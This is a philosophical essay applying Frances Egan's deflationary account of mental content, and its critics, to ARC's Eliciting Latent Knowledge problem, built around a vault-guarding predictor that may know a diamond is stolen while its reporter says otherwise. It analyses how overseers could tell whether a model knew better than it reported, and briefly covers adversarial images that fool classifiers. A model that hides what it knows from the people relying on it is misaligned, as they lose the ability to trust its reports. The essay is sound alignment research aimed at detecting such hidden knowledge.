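Suppose a sensor made of such parts helps with a visual task by computing AND, and someone moves it to an auditory system, where it has to compute OR to be useful. Shagrir thinks we would say that it now computes a different function, although nothing inside it has changed. Its internal physical properties can't determine which function it computes, because they support both. He concludes that this depends at least partly on what the sensor's states represent. The sensor computes AND if low and medium outputs both mean "apple" and high means "orange", but it computes OR if medium also means "orange".

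Orlandi raises a similar doubt using the example of a barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. Orlandi thinks that even if a filter in the ear computed the same function as Marr's filter in the eye, it would be an open question whether their states were of the same kind, because what a state represents may partly determine what kind of state it is.

Shagrir is comfortable with his conclusion because he thinks that representing things is part of computing. Egan would be much less comfortable with it, since she holds that computational structures are as real as maps and written texts. In his commentary on her 2025 book, Shagrir argues that if content helps determine which function a system computes, and content is a gloss, then computation is partly a gloss too.

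Egan could try to keep the device in the theory without saying whether it computes AND or OR. But the mathematical function is the first item in her theory proper, and Shagrir points out that a theory that doesn't distinguish the AND explanation from the OR explanation has no place for mathematical content. That content would then belong in the gloss, along with content about edges and flies.

### What a voltmeter can settle

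In her reply, Egan discusses a simpler example from Shagrir's commentary. A gate connects two touch sensors to a robot arm. Its output is low only when both inputs are low. In one set-up, a touch sends the gate a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. In the other, a touch sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm.

| Sensors touched | First set-up: inputs and output | First set-up: arm | Second set-up: inputs and output | Second set-up: arm |
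|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Low, low → low | Still | High, high → high | Still |
| One | High, low → high | Moves | Low, high → high | Still |
| Both | High, high → high | Moves | Low, low → low | Moves |

The arm moves in response to either touch in the first set-up but only to both together in the second, so we explain its movements by OR in the first case and AND in the second. Shagrir says the difference lies in what the voltages represent, while Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that it lies in what they cause. How the gate reacts to a given voltage depends on its own organisation, and the relevant facts outside the gate are also causal. Once we have described how the gate behaves at each voltage, she says, we don't need content to determine which function it computes.

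Egan is right about this example. Anyone with a voltmeter could find out which voltage a touch produces and which voltage moves the arm without asking what either voltage means. Shagrir has shown that we must look outside the gate, but the facts we find there needn't be about meaning.

In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir separate uncertainty about how to group physical states from uncertainty about how to interpret the groups. The arm example involves only interpretation, since high and low voltages are always in separate groups and we are choosing only which to call 1. The three-level device is harder because we also have to decide which group medium voltage belongs in.

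Attaching an arm that moves only when the output is high would seem to favour AND. But Shagrir describes an arm that makes a large movement when the output is high, a medium one when it is medium, and none when it is low. To choose between AND and OR, we then have to decide whether a medium movement counts as moving. We might look at what the arm achieves and find that only a large movement reaches the apples, but then a medium movement may reach the small apples. Shagrir allows that some causal fact further out might settle every such case, but says nobody has yet shown this.

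Egan could reply that the complete description has three levels of input, three of output and three kinds of movement, all causal and none uncertain. Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo hold that something like this fuller structure determines what a system computes. Shagrir objects that we could then hardly ever say that two physical systems compute the same function, because one might respond to one more voltage level than the other. If a factory made sensors that work by computing AND, and an inspector discovered that some of them had a third level that played no part in their work, we would surely still say that they all compute AND. This is a serious objection for Egan, who values mathematical descriptions partly because one description can fit many different mechanisms.

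A better reply for Egan is that the three-level device implements AND under one grouping and OR under the other, and that both are facts about the device. Shagrir accepts both facts, since he thinks that implementing a function is a physical matter and that only computing requires more. We have to choose which fact to cite when we explain something the device does, but what we are explaining can guide that choice.

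In another of Shagrir's cases, a device gives a medium or high output for oranges and a low output for apples, and it is connected to an arm that moves only when the output is high. OR explains how the device sorts fruit, and AND explains when the arm moves. Shagrir treats sorting fruit as a task that involves content, and concludes that content determines the choice of OR. Egan could instead describe the task by saying which outputs go with which fruit. Her explanation would then not involve content, but it would still depend on somebody's decision to ask about the fruit and not the arm.

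Shagrir's own solution would be of little use to the owner of the vault. In a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), he says that if a system's internal states have no content, there is no definite answer to what it computes. We were hoping to examine the predictor's computation to find out whether its states have content, so we can't use their content to decide which computation to examine.

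### Presidents in the adding machine

Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, attacks the numbers directly. He lists five widely accepted tests for a theory of content:

- It should allow representations to be wrong.
- It should give them determinate contents.
- It should fit the actual practice of cognitive science.
- It should explain content in terms that don't already involve meaning.
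- It should avoid implying that all sorts of ordinary things are representations.

For the sake of argument, Facchin grants that Egan can deal with these tests for cognitive content. When scientists say that a state represents edges, the content they assign is determinate enough. Cognitive content fails the fourth test, because scientists' explanatory interests already involve meaning, but this doesn't harm Egan's view, since cognitive content is not part of the theory. Facchin argues that mathematical content does have to pass, because it is part of the theory.

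Facchin sees no principled reason to say that the states of an adding device represent numbers rather than US presidents. Suppose the device adds whole numbers from 1 to 9, so its outputs range from 2 to 18. We can replace each number with the president who came at that place in the sequence. When the device takes 7 and 9 and returns 16, we can equally well say that it takes Jackson and Harrison and returns Lincoln.

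Even knowing which function a device computes may not tell us what its signals stand for. For example, a device might turn each of two signals into the other. If the signals stand for "true" and "false", the device computes negation whichever signal we call "true", so knowing that it negates doesn't tell us what either signal stands for. Facchin adds that building the device into a larger machine doesn't help, because we can swap "true" and "false" throughout the machine and still describe it as computing some function.

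He also suspects that Egan's account is circular. She seems to hold that a system computes a function because its states represent the function's inputs and outputs. But she also seems to hold that the states represent those inputs and outputs because we can map the system onto the function, and she can't use each of these to explain the other.

In her book, according to Shagrir, Egan dismisses the deviant interpretations as unexplanatory because mathematical content is there to describe the causal organisation behind a capacity. Together with her comparison between mathematical content and measurement, this answers much of Facchin's complaint. An object has a definite mass even though we can state it in grams or ounces. And the account isn't circular if the causal organisation comes first and the numbers are only our way of describing it. Orlandi says that a realist will still ask why the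 mapping works so well, and will answer that the system computes with states that have content. For the adding device, however, it is enough to give the simpler answer that the changes from one state to another have the same structure as addition.

They also have the same structure as the operation on presidents, so "Jackson and Harrison give Lincoln" describes the causal organisation just as accurately as "7 and 9 give 16". We prefer the numbers because we already know how to add. That is a good reason to use them, but it is a fact about us, so Egan escapes the charge only by making mathematical content depend on what we find useful. She seems willing to accept this, since she says that all content attribution has a pragmatic rationale.

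### The altered photograph

Facchin's other objection concerns neural networks that classify images. A change to a photograph that is too small for people to notice, sometimes to a single pixel, can make a network misclassify it with high confidence. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. It will often cause a second network to make the same mistake, even if the two networks have different numbers of layers and different weights.

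Facchin argues that mathematical content can't explain this pattern. People built these networks to compute a function from images to probabilities for the possible labels, yet were surprised that small changes could fool them. Networks with different internal numbers also make matching mistakes. He adds that the existing explanations refer to cognitive content. Zhou and Firestone, for example, suggested that the networks fail to distinguish looking like something from looking as if it *is* that thing. A plush tiger looks like a tiger but doesn't look as if it is one.

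This argument is less convincing than his argument about the presidents. If we know that a network turns images into probabilities, we know only what type of function it computes, and even someone with every weight written down might have no idea how the function behaves near a particular image. If two networks make the same mistake on the same image, their functions agree there, even if their weights are very different. Regularities in the images may explain why they agree, and these would belong to Egan's ecological component. Facchin considers this reply and answers that adversarial examples can still transfer when the networks learn from different sets of images. But different sets of images can share many regularities.

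Another explanation he cites, by Ilyas and colleagues, fits this reply fairly well. They divide the features that help a network choose the right label into those that stay useful after a small alteration and those that don't. They say the mistakes occur because the network relies on the second kind. Facchin rightly objects that human judgements of similarity determine which alterations count as small. But these judgements help to pick out the mistakes that need explaining, and it doesn't follow that the network's states represent anything.

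### How neuroscientists find the vehicles

Mace and Roskies argue that scientists rely on content even to identify vehicles, which ought to depend less on interpretation than numbers do. Neuroscientists have to pick vehicles out from everything else the brain is doing. They look for a signal that correlates with an experimental variable, such as the start of a cue or a feature of a picture, and provisionally say that the signal represents that variable. They then revise their choice of signal, its supposed content and the function together. They may start by counting how often one cell fires and end up studying the timing of its firing, or the activity of a population of cells.

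Mace and Roskies accept that a finished theory might describe all this in purely causal terms. But they think it would be wrong to base an account of the science on the finished theory alone, since scientists relied so heavily on content to find the vehicles. They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist about vehicles as well as content, or a realist about both. Kirchhoff has a related worry that Egan confuses a computational model with the system it models, but Egan denies this.

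Egan replies that her account already allows for provisional content, which a scientist can revise after finding out exactly what makes the cells respond. She thinks it doesn't follow that the vehicles have that content essentially, or that the content belongs in the theory. This seems right, because people often find things using descriptions they later drop, and what they found doesn't depend on the description.

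Experiments can settle some of the uncertainty about vehicles too. If a scientist could change the timing of a cell's firing without changing its rate, and the later stages carried on as before, the rate would be the better candidate for the vehicle, and she wouldn't have to interpret either one to find this out. But rate might matter for one of the animal's abilities and timing for another. The choice of vehicle would then depend on which ability she wanted to explain.

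Egan also replies that a theory should hold even where a particular gloss doesn't apply. This is a good reason to leave "edge" out of the theory, however useful the word was in the laboratory, but it has an awkward consequence for the three-level device. The table of voltages is correct in every environment, while an explanation that cites AND works only where the difference between low and medium doesn't matter to the result we want to explain. If the theory may contain only what applies everywhere, it can include the fact that the device implements both AND and OR, but the preference for one of them has to go into the gloss.

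### Who decides what needs explaining

The reader who questioned Egan under her 2026 précis made this complaint in a more general form. He took her concession that relevance is partly pragmatic as confirmation that scientists must interpret the animal before they can pick out the relevant correlations. He wrote that calling something a prey-catching mechanism is already an interpretation, because we could describe the same events in the frog purely in terms of physiology, chemistry or heat. If usefulness to us helps decide which correlations are relevant, it affects the whole theory, and Egan can't keep the theory separate from the gloss.

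Egan agreed that scientists describe the capacity in terms that involve meaning, and that their goals come before their theories. But she denied that the explanation must therefore involve meaning too. Her point is sound, and it applies outside the study of the mind. For example, someone can explain why a house feels cold in terms of draughts and heat loss, without referring to feelings.

But the reader also objected to how scientists choose what goes into the explanation, and Egan's answer doesn't address that. An explanation can be free of meaning and still depend on what somebody wanted to know. Egan needs only the freedom from meaning, because she wants to show that the science of the mind doesn't assume what it sets out to explain. Her replies to Shagrir, to Mace and Roskies and to this reader largely succeed on that point. Explanation-based machine knowledge needs more, because the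 explanation is supposed to identify what the predictor knows regardless of our interests.

Suppose that one unit in the predictor is low when the camera's view is clear, medium when something covers part of the lens, and high when a screen covers all of it. Later stages use all three levels to forecast the footage. Everyone can agree on this much without saying what the unit means. Now something covers a corner of the lens, and the owner asks whether the diamond looks safe on camera for the normal reason. The answer is yes if we group medium with low, because the mechanism is then in its usual condition, and no if we group medium with high, because it is then in the condition that goes with screens. We can't determine which grouping to use from a complete description of the unit, though an owner who fears thieves has a good reason to choose the second.

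The choice of grouping matters only for the medium level. Both groupings separate a clear lens from a completely covered one, just as the AND and OR descriptions of Shagrir's device agree whenever both inputs are high or both are low.

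## Would "the model knows the diamond is gone" be a gloss?

Suppose everyone agrees on how to describe the predictor. They agree on which functions it computes and how to group its internal states, and they have a complete explanation of why it forecasts the footage so well. We might expect them also to agree on whether it knows that the diamond is gone. Egan's view suggests an argument that they needn't:

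1. The predictor knows that the diamond is gone only if one of its states has the content "the diamond is gone".
2. The explanation of its forecasts doesn't assign that content to any of its states.
3. We assign content to its states partly to suit our own purposes.
4. So the explanation alone doesn't settle whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone.

This argument is a reconstruction that applies what Egan says about brains and people to ARC's example, and neither she nor ARC is responsible for it. Williams and colleagues mention several attempts by philosophers to apply other theories of content to neural networks, including work by Harding in 2023 that makes those theories' criteria testable on a model. *What Is a Mental State?*, a personal note on minds "including frontier AI", does discuss Egan's view, but as one of two deflationary positions to answer before setting out its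 own account.

The explanation can still rule knowledge out, which limits the conclusion. If nothing in the predictor would differ depending on whether the diamond is there, the predictor doesn't know that the diamond is gone, whatever we want to explain. So the argument matters only when something in the predictor would differ.

### Belief without an inner sentence

Egan would reject the first premise as it stands. The third chapter of her 2025 book is about our everyday talk of what people believe. It began as one of her Jean Nicod lectures, which FMSH's prize page, *Mary Frances Egan*, lists as "Belief and its Linguistic Representation".

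In a passage Orlandi quotes, Egan writes that someone who believes it is raining has a "causal complex", a set of internal causes of what she does, which we specify with the words "that it is raining". Egan denies that the believer stands in a special relation to something inside her that means "it is raining". She extends her comparison with measurement to belief. Just as there is nothing numerical about a room at 20°C, the belief needn't have parts that correspond to the subject and verb of "it is raining". Egan calls common-sense psychology shallow in this respect, since it leaves open how the brain realizes our beliefs.

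On this account, we can say that the predictor believes the diamond is gone without first finding a state that means "the diamond is gone". The relevant causes might be spread over thousands of units, none of which has much to do with diamonds on its own. We should therefore replace the first premise with something like this: when we say that the predictor knows the diamond is gone, we are, in part, using the words "the diamond is gone" to specify a set of causes inside it. The rest of the argument holds, because we still have to choose the words.

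"In part" is there because knowing takes more than believing. The diamond must really be gone, and the predictor mustn't be right by luck. Egan mentions knowledge mainly when she describes what cognitive scientists set out to explain, such as an organism's knowing where an object is. Vision scientists can take such knowledge for granted, since people obviously know where their cups are. ARC, by contrast, observes a predictor that forecasts footage well and must infer its knowledge of the diamond.

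*Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* quotes Egan's answer to an old puzzle about twins, which bears on how freely we can choose the words of a gloss. Oscar lives on Earth, and his physical duplicate lives on a planet whose seas and rivers contain "twater", a different liquid that looks just like water. We say that Oscar has thoughts about water and his twin has thoughts about twater. Egan thinks the two contents pick out the same set of causes in both men, much as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature.

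The review objects that 212°F and 100°C are the same property, whereas water and twater are different substances. This is a good objection, and it is even more troublesome for the vault. Converting a thermometer reading between scales can't make a true report false. But suppose one person describes a state of the predictor as "the diamond is on the pedestal" and another describes it as "something that looks like the diamond is on the pedestal". If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and the state doesn't change, the first description becomes false of the room while the second stays true. Both descriptions may pick out the same causes equally well, but the owner can lose his diamond by relying on the first.

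Orlandi raises a related doubt about what choosing a different scale would amount to for beliefs, and adds that an ascription has to identify the causes of the right behaviour. If we say someone believes it is raining, we should be picking out whatever makes her take an umbrella, not whatever makes her laugh uncontrollably. The predictor gives us much less behaviour to go on. It never calls the police or checks the locks, so we can look only at its forecasts and how they would change in other situations.

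Talk of belief has a second use among people. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, a response to comments on her book, Egan describes common-sense psychology as a way of attributing causes to behaviour that also lets us judge it as rational. It helps to shape behaviour to our standards, which makes people easier to predict. If a guard says he believes the diamond is gone and then locks up as usual, we ask him to explain himself, and he will probably either raise the alarm or take back what he said. Such demands help to keep a person's inner states in line with the sentences we use to describe them. The predictor has never faced such demands. Its training corrected its forecasts, so we have less reason to expect its inner states to fit a sentence like "the diamond is gone".

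### Whether the explanation leaves content out

The second premise can be challenged, because some explanations of neural networks seem to include content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers networks that we can describe with a simpler causal model. In one example, the model has a variable for whether two of the inputs are the same. The variable's place in the model allows us to say that it represents sameness. It is then natural to say that the parts of the network that realize the variable share that content. If the inputs are facial expressions, those parts represent that two expressions match.

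But we can use the causal model to assign content to the network's internal variables only if we have already decided what its inputs and outputs represent, as the paper acknowledges. The predictor's inputs are footage and planned actions, and its outputs are more footage. If we start from these and work inwards, we may find a variable for whether a bright patch will stay where it is. To find one for whether the *diamond* will stay where it is, we would first have to assume that the patch stands for a diamond.

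Mace and Roskies would object for a different reason, since they think researchers need content to find the relevant states. Someone searching the predictor would probably sort the training cases into "diamond present" and "diamond absent" and look for activity that differs between them. In her reply, Egan distinguishes the variables researchers use in such a search from content, and the vault example gives this distinction some support. A second researcher could sort the same cases into "looks like a diamond" and "doesn't look like a diamond", get the same two groups, and so find the same state.

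Egan says in the same reply that this leaves one question between her and the realists, whether such variables fix content completely or only together with the theorist's goals. The same question underlies the third premise. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, quotes a passage from the book that makes Egan's answer more precise. Egan accepts that cognitive science can show that a creature's activity is *directed* at parts of the world, but she denies that this directedness provides a determinate content or conditions for being correct, which a gloss has to add. The predictor's forecasts might be directed at the diamond in this sense if they would change whenever someone moved it, but that would not settle what the predictor takes to be true.

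Chirimuuta thinks we should not go on to conclude that ordinary talk of meaning is second-rate. Scientists restrict their explanations to causes, so it is no discovery that meaning doesn't appear in them. Our practice of giving and asking for reasons may be in good order without help from science. If so, the third premise may be false of people, who take part in that practice. This defence is harder to extend to the predictor, which never gives reasons. A reporter could give reasons on its behalf, but we would first need to know whether the reporter was telling us what the predictor knows.

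### The state D

Suppose researchers find a state in the predictor, D, that in every training case is on if the diamond is in the vault and off if it isn't. But the training cases are easy ones, in which two other things accompany the diamond: something with the shape and sparkle of a diamond is in view of the cameras, and a person watching the footage would believe that the diamond is there. Later stages of the predictor use D to forecast how the stone will glint as the lights change.

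The researchers run the predictor on three new cases. In the first, a thief has swapped the diamond for an excellent fake, and D is on. In the second, he has put a screen showing a picture of the untouched room in front of the camera and taken the diamond. D is off, and the predictor correctly forecasts a picture in which nothing glints. In the third, he has put up the same screen but left the diamond in place, and D is off again.

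The table shows whether D is right or wrong in each case under three interpretations, assuming that "off" means the opposite of "on".

| Case | D | "The diamond is in the vault" | "Something diamond-like is in view" | "A viewer would believe the diamond is there" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, diamond in place | On | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Training, pedestal visibly empty | Off | Correct | Correct | Correct |
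| Fake on the pedestal | On | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| Screen up, diamond taken | Off | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Screen up, diamond in place | Off | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |

Everyone can agree on the column for D, whatever they want to explain. D is off behind the screen whether or not the thief takes the diamond. So if D means "the diamond is in the vault", it is correct in the fourth case only by coincidence. If no other state of the predictor varies with the theft, the predictor doesn't know in that case that the diamond is gone, and no choice of gloss can change this.

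The facts also count against the interpretation about a viewer's belief. Egan requires that a system use a state in a way that helps with the task we are explaining, which so far has been forecasting. D's correlation with a viewer's beliefs can't explain why the predictor forecasts the footage well, because a viewer forms those beliefs after seeing the footage and they don't affect what it shows. D's correlation with diamond-like objects can explain this, because these objects reflect light into the camera. The two mistakes alone aren't enough to eliminate the interpretation, since any state with content can be wrong sometimes.

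That leaves "diamond" and "diamond-like object", which are much harder to choose between. People who favour either one agree that D is on when the fake is there, and disagree only about whether to call this a mistake. According to Egan, we count a state as accurate when its normal stimulus causes it and as mistaken when something else does. But D's normal stimulus in training was both a diamond and a diamond-like object, just as the frog's was both a fly and a small dark moving thing.

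More experiments would narrow the options a little. For example, the researchers could use a stone with the right shape and no sparkle to find out whether D needs both. But an experiment like this only shows when D is on, and we would still have to decide whether D *ought* to have been on.

D would never be wrong if it meant "diamond-like object", but that isn't enough reason to choose that reading. We could always give D a perfect record by letting it mean "whatever turns D on". If dust on a lens ever turned D on, dust would then be part of what D is about. D could never be wrong, so there would be no point in asking whether it was right.

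### Forecasting footage and guarding a diamond

A vision scientist has an advantage here because she starts with something people are good at, and Egan says this capacity is the main constraint on her search for content. Since she is explaining vision, she looks for things that affect light. The predictor is good at forecasting what cameras will show. When the fake is on the pedestal, it forecasts a sparkling stone and the footage shows one, so an account of forecasting has no error to explain. But D has misled the owner, who wants to know about his diamond.

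So whether D was in error about the same event depends on which of the two things we are explaining. If we are explaining forecasts, we have good reason to prefer the interpretation on which D was right. A forecast of how a stone will look depends on how the stone reflects light and whether it will stay put. A good fake matches the diamond in both respects, and what the stone is made of makes no difference to the footage. Neither does who owns it. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with another real diamond of exactly the same cut. The owner's diamond is gone, even though a jeweller might find nothing wrong.

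Egan also says that a theorist may take a state to represent something in the image because too many different things can cause it. Zero-crossings, for example, represent sudden changes of intensity in the image. Diamonds, glass copies and clever projections might all turn D on, so someone explaining the forecasts could reasonably say that D represents a diamond-like pattern in the picture. That would be even less useful to the owner than "diamond-like object".

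Suppose the SmartVault's makers sell a copy of the predictor to a film studio, which uses it to generate shots of a vault that doesn't exist. The copy has the same weights as the original, and the same account of the network explains how it turns earlier footage into later footage. People at the studio might say that D means there is a diamond in the shot, but none of them would say it means the diamond is in the vault. In the SmartVault, however, the predictor is part of a system for protecting a diamond, and D affects which plan the system chooses. If we want to explain how that system protects its diamond, "the diamond is in the vault" is a sensible gloss on D, and D's response to the fake is a mistake. This fits Egan's claim that we would assign different contents to a mechanism's states if the mechanism served a different capacity.

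A third target brings back the interpretation we eliminated. The SmartVault searches for plans whose footage people will like, so we might want to explain why people rate its plans so highly. For that purpose, it matters that D correlates with what viewers believe. Their beliefs were irrelevant earlier because we had chosen forecasting as the target. D would still be a poor guide to ratings when there is a screen, because viewers are happy and D is off, but we could count those cases as mistakes.

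Someone who wants the explanation to settle the matter could reply that the predictor has its own target, which is whatever training rewarded. This reply is reasonable and close to Shea's view that a system's history determines what counts as success. It would also fit the proposal in *What Is a Mental State?* that mental states depend partly on how they respond to accuracy. It would give an answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. But training rewarded the predictor for being accurate about footage, so the answer is likely to concern footage too. The owner would have to add that D matters because it serves his own purpose of learning about the diamond.

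### ARC's conditions in Egan's terms

ARC's list of signs that a model knew a better answer than it gave fits Egan's categories well. One condition is that a feature of the model's computation correlates with some fact Z and that this correlation lowers the model's loss. Egan would put the correlation in the ecological component of her theory proper, and the way the model uses the feature in the rest of it. She could accept the whole condition without saying that the feature represents anything.

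The word "about" on the list applies to the question. ARC requires that the question be plainly about Z, as people use the words, but not that anything inside the model be about Z. This is sensible, since the owner means his diamond when he asks about it. The gloss comes in at the next step, when the breaker concludes that the model *knew* the answer. He is using the subject of the owner's question to describe a state of the predictor.

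Applying the list to D shows how much this matters. In the first case, the fake, the owner asks "Is the diamond in the vault?" and the reporter wrongly answers yes. ARC's last condition requires the predictor's forecast to do much better in the real world, where the stone is a fake, than it would have done if the stone were real. The forecast does no better, because the footage would be the same either way. So we have no grounds to say the predictor knows about the fake.

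In the screen case, the owner asks "Is anything diamond-like in view?" and the reporter again wrongly answers yes. This time the predictor has forecast a picture in which nothing glints. That forecast is right with the screen up but would have been wrong with a clear view of the stone, and D makes the difference. If the remaining conditions hold too, we have good evidence that the predictor knew better.

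We reached both verdicts without deciding what D means. Once the owner has asked a definite question, nearly everything else on the list concerns correlations, causes and losses. This is probably the best defence of ARC's informal approach against Egan. She can still say that "knew better" is a gloss on these facts, but the owner's question largely determines that gloss.

His purposes may also affect the result through ARC's last condition, which compares the real world with "some kind of counterfactual" that we have to choose. Suppose that thieves who swap diamonds always leave a scratch on the pedestal, too small for a viewer to notice, and that the predictor has a state that responds to these scratches and helps it forecast them. If we imagine a real diamond on the scratched pedestal, the forecast would do just as well, so the condition fails. If we imagine instead that the thief never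 came, there would be no scratch and the forecast would do worse, and if it did enough worse the condition would hold. Someone studying how the predictor recognises diamonds would make the first comparison, because it changes only the stone. The owner would make the second, because he is worried about thieves.

### Stakes, standards and contents

Epistemologists also argue about whether our interests affect what anyone knows. They mostly argue about how much evidence knowledge requires. Jason Stanley, and separately Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, hold that the amount can depend on what is at stake for the person said to know. Fantl and McGrath connect knowing something with being in a position to act on it.

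For example, suppose the owner's evidence makes it 99% likely that the diamond is safe, and he can pay £1,000 for a check that would let him recover it if it isn't. If the diamond is worth £10,000, skipping the check costs him £100 on average, so he can reasonably act as though the diamond is safe. If it is worth £10 million, skipping the check costs him £100,000 on average, so he should pay for it. On a view like Fantl and McGrath's, he may know that the diamond is safe in the first case and not in the second, though his evidence is the same.

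It isn't obvious how to apply this to the predictor, which has nothing to lose if a thief takes the diamond. Even if we count its training losses as its stakes, they don't go up with the price of diamonds. The view applies much more naturally to the owner after he has heard the report. The predictor might then know something that the owner doesn't come to know from its report, because he has more at stake.

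Contextualists, such as Stewart Cohen and Keith DeRose, hold instead that the standards for knowledge depend on who is speaking. A visitor looking round the building may truly say that the predictor knows the lens is clear, while an insurer considering ways to deceive the predictor may truly say that it doesn't. They don't contradict each other, because the standard for "knows" is higher in the insurer's conversation.

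Egan's claim differs from both because it concerns *what* the predictor is supposed to know. We could agree that D means "the diamond is in the vault" and still disagree about how reliable D has to be before we call it knowledge. We could also agree on the stakes and the standards without knowing whether D is about diamonds or diamond-like objects. The insurer might insist on a million more tests of D, with real diamonds and every kind of fake. She would learn exactly which stones activate D, but not whether D was mistaken about the fakes.

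## Can a worst-case requirement rest on interest-relative knowledge?

In the earlier case, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, and a state in the predictor responds to the scratch that such thieves always leave. The owner asks whether his diamond is there, and the reporter's answer is yes. ARC's breaker presents this as a counterexample to the training method, arguing that the predictor knew about the swap, since the state that accompanies swaps was active. The builder replies that the state is about scratches, so the predictor knew nothing about the diamond and there was nothing for the reporter to reveal.

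The builder and the breaker agree about every cause and correlation in the network. If what the predictor knows also depends on what we want to explain, the builder can answer any counterexample by choosing to explain something else. The breaker can likewise choose what to explain so that any convenient correlation counts as knowledge. The worst-case requirement then looks ill-defined, because nobody could show that a method meets or violates it.

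Only one part of the requirement has this problem. The formal statement by Christiano and colleagues requires the model with a reporter to run in about the same time as it would without one and to do about as well at its original task. We could check these conditions by measuring running time and loss. The statement also requires that the model never give an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another, and we have no way to measure that.

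### Counting only the clear cases

ARC's main defence is the word "unambiguously", which requires the breaker to find a case so plain that the builder can't credibly deny it. Christiano and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, a robber quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off. In the second, someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. Only the first would count against a method, because it is a central example of robbery and the second is borderline. They consider the failures found so far to be blatant.

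This is a good reply for existing methods. We don't need an exact boundary for "bald" to say that a man with no hair is bald, and the builder can't defend the human simulator by pointing to cases near the boundary. The reply also works if knowledge depends on purposes. We could list the purposes a reasonable questioner might have and count a failure only if the predictor knew better relative to all of them. The scratch would no longer count, since the builder and the breaker each have a reasonable purpose, but many other counterexamples would remain.

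The restriction is less helpful for showing that a method works. One clear failure is enough to reject a method, but a method with no clear failures may still have many ambiguous ones. Christiano and colleagues think such a method might be good enough to use safely, because we want futures in which people are plainly alive and well, and something has already gone wrong if it is ambiguous whether they are.

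That argument concerns ambiguity about the world, while Egan's challenge concerns ambiguity about what the model knows, and either can occur without the other. Replacing a diamond's atoms over many years makes it unclear whether the original diamond is still there. In the scratch case, the diamond is plainly gone, and it is unclear only whether the predictor knew. Nothing guarantees that the predictor's state will be clear when harm occurs, so an ordinary theft could fail to count against the method because that state was hard to interpret.

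Arguments that ELK is *impossible* face the same difficulty, because they often rely on murky cases. If someone describes a predictor whose knowledge no reporter could extract, we first have to agree that the predictor had that knowledge. A formal definition can help with part of this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams, which can describe how an agent's training environment relates to its own representation of the world, to separate observable from hidden variables and to define exactly what it means for an agent to be honest. The paper also shows that, under certain circumstances, correct feedback during training can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly. But to apply such a definition to a trained network, we have to say how the network represents the world, and the builder and the breaker could give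 different descriptions of the state that responds to scratches.

### Whether every case has a true answer

One attempt at an impossibility argument also assumes that every question has a true answer in every case. Suppose a method takes correct answers to a set of easy cases and returns a reporter that never answers yes when the true answer is no, and that correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the set. If we start with 1,000 easy cases, we now have at least 1,001, and we can run the method again on the larger set. If this process never gets stuck, a small set of easy cases eventually gives us a reporter that answers yes in every case where the true answer is yes.

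This seems doubtful, because some cases appear to depend on what we value. For example, a surgical robot could turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because ordinary food would no longer suit its body chemistry. The reporter should not say that this dog is healthy, but it seems fine for it to say that a mirror-imaged diamond is still in the vault. Both cases involve the same geometrical change, and it is hard to see how the reporter could learn from 1,000 ordinary examples which changes matter to us.

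A defender of ELK can reject the assumption and let the reporter answer "unclear". The process would then stop when it ran out of clear cases. A planner could still protect the diamond by choosing only plans that get a "yes". It would pass over some good plans, but that would harm the owner less than a theft.

The reporter would still have to recognise unclear cases as unclear. A person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules might examine the dog and call it healthy, so training on that person's judgements wouldn't teach the reporter that the case is unclear. But the answer to "Will the dog be able to live on ordinary food?" is plainly no. We may avoid many of these difficulties by asking several concrete questions instead of one that relies on a word like "healthy". This is roughly ARC's policy, and it makes the requirement clearer by making it narrower. Christiano and colleagues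 accept that the reporter won't mention important events that people have no way to ask about.

### Fixing the purposes first

A building code can require every door to be wide enough. Whether a door is wide enough depends on who needs to get through it, but if the code specifies that a wheelchair must fit, that standard applies to every door in every future building. A builder can't later defend a narrower door by saying that people can walk through it.

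We can treat knowledge the same way by having the owner state his purposes before anyone trains a predictor. He might say that he wants to protect this particular diamond, not a lookalike, and to compare each plan with one in which no thief came. Those choices would settle the scratch case in the breaker's favour, because the state would have been different if the thief had stayed away.

To see why the order matters, let *I* stand for the purposes, *T* for a training method, *M* for a predictor with its reporter, *x* for an input and *Q* for a question. A failure means that the reporter gives an answer that the predictor knows, relative to *I*, to be worse than another. The requirement could then take either of two forms:

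- With *I* fixed first, we need a *T* such that for every *M* it might produce, every *x* and every *Q*, there is no failure relative to *I*.
- With *I* chosen last, we need a *T* such that for every *M* it might produce, every *x* and every *Q*, there is *some I* relative to which there is no failure.

The first is a real worst-case requirement because it covers every predictor and every input, even though "knows" is interest-relative. The second is much weaker, because the builder can look at the wrong answer and then find a purpose that excuses it. If the *breaker* chooses the purpose last, the requirement is much stronger, because the method must avoid failure relative to every purpose anyone might have.

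The rule about clear cases has the same form as the weaker version. If a failure counts only when the predictor knew better relative to *every* reasonable purpose, the builder can excuse a failure by finding one reasonable purpose relative to which the predictor didn't know better. So how demanding the rule is depends on the list of reasonable purposes, which we also have to fix in advance.

Fixing purposes first has a drawback, because the owner has to state them in the words he has. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while their AI's model of the world contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, since something real caused the pattern that people explain by miasma. If a poisoner had targeted the guests, they would like it to say that miasma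 wasn't the cause. But they wouldn't accept a mistake about miasma as a counterexample, because the miasma theory is too poor to give the question a clear meaning.

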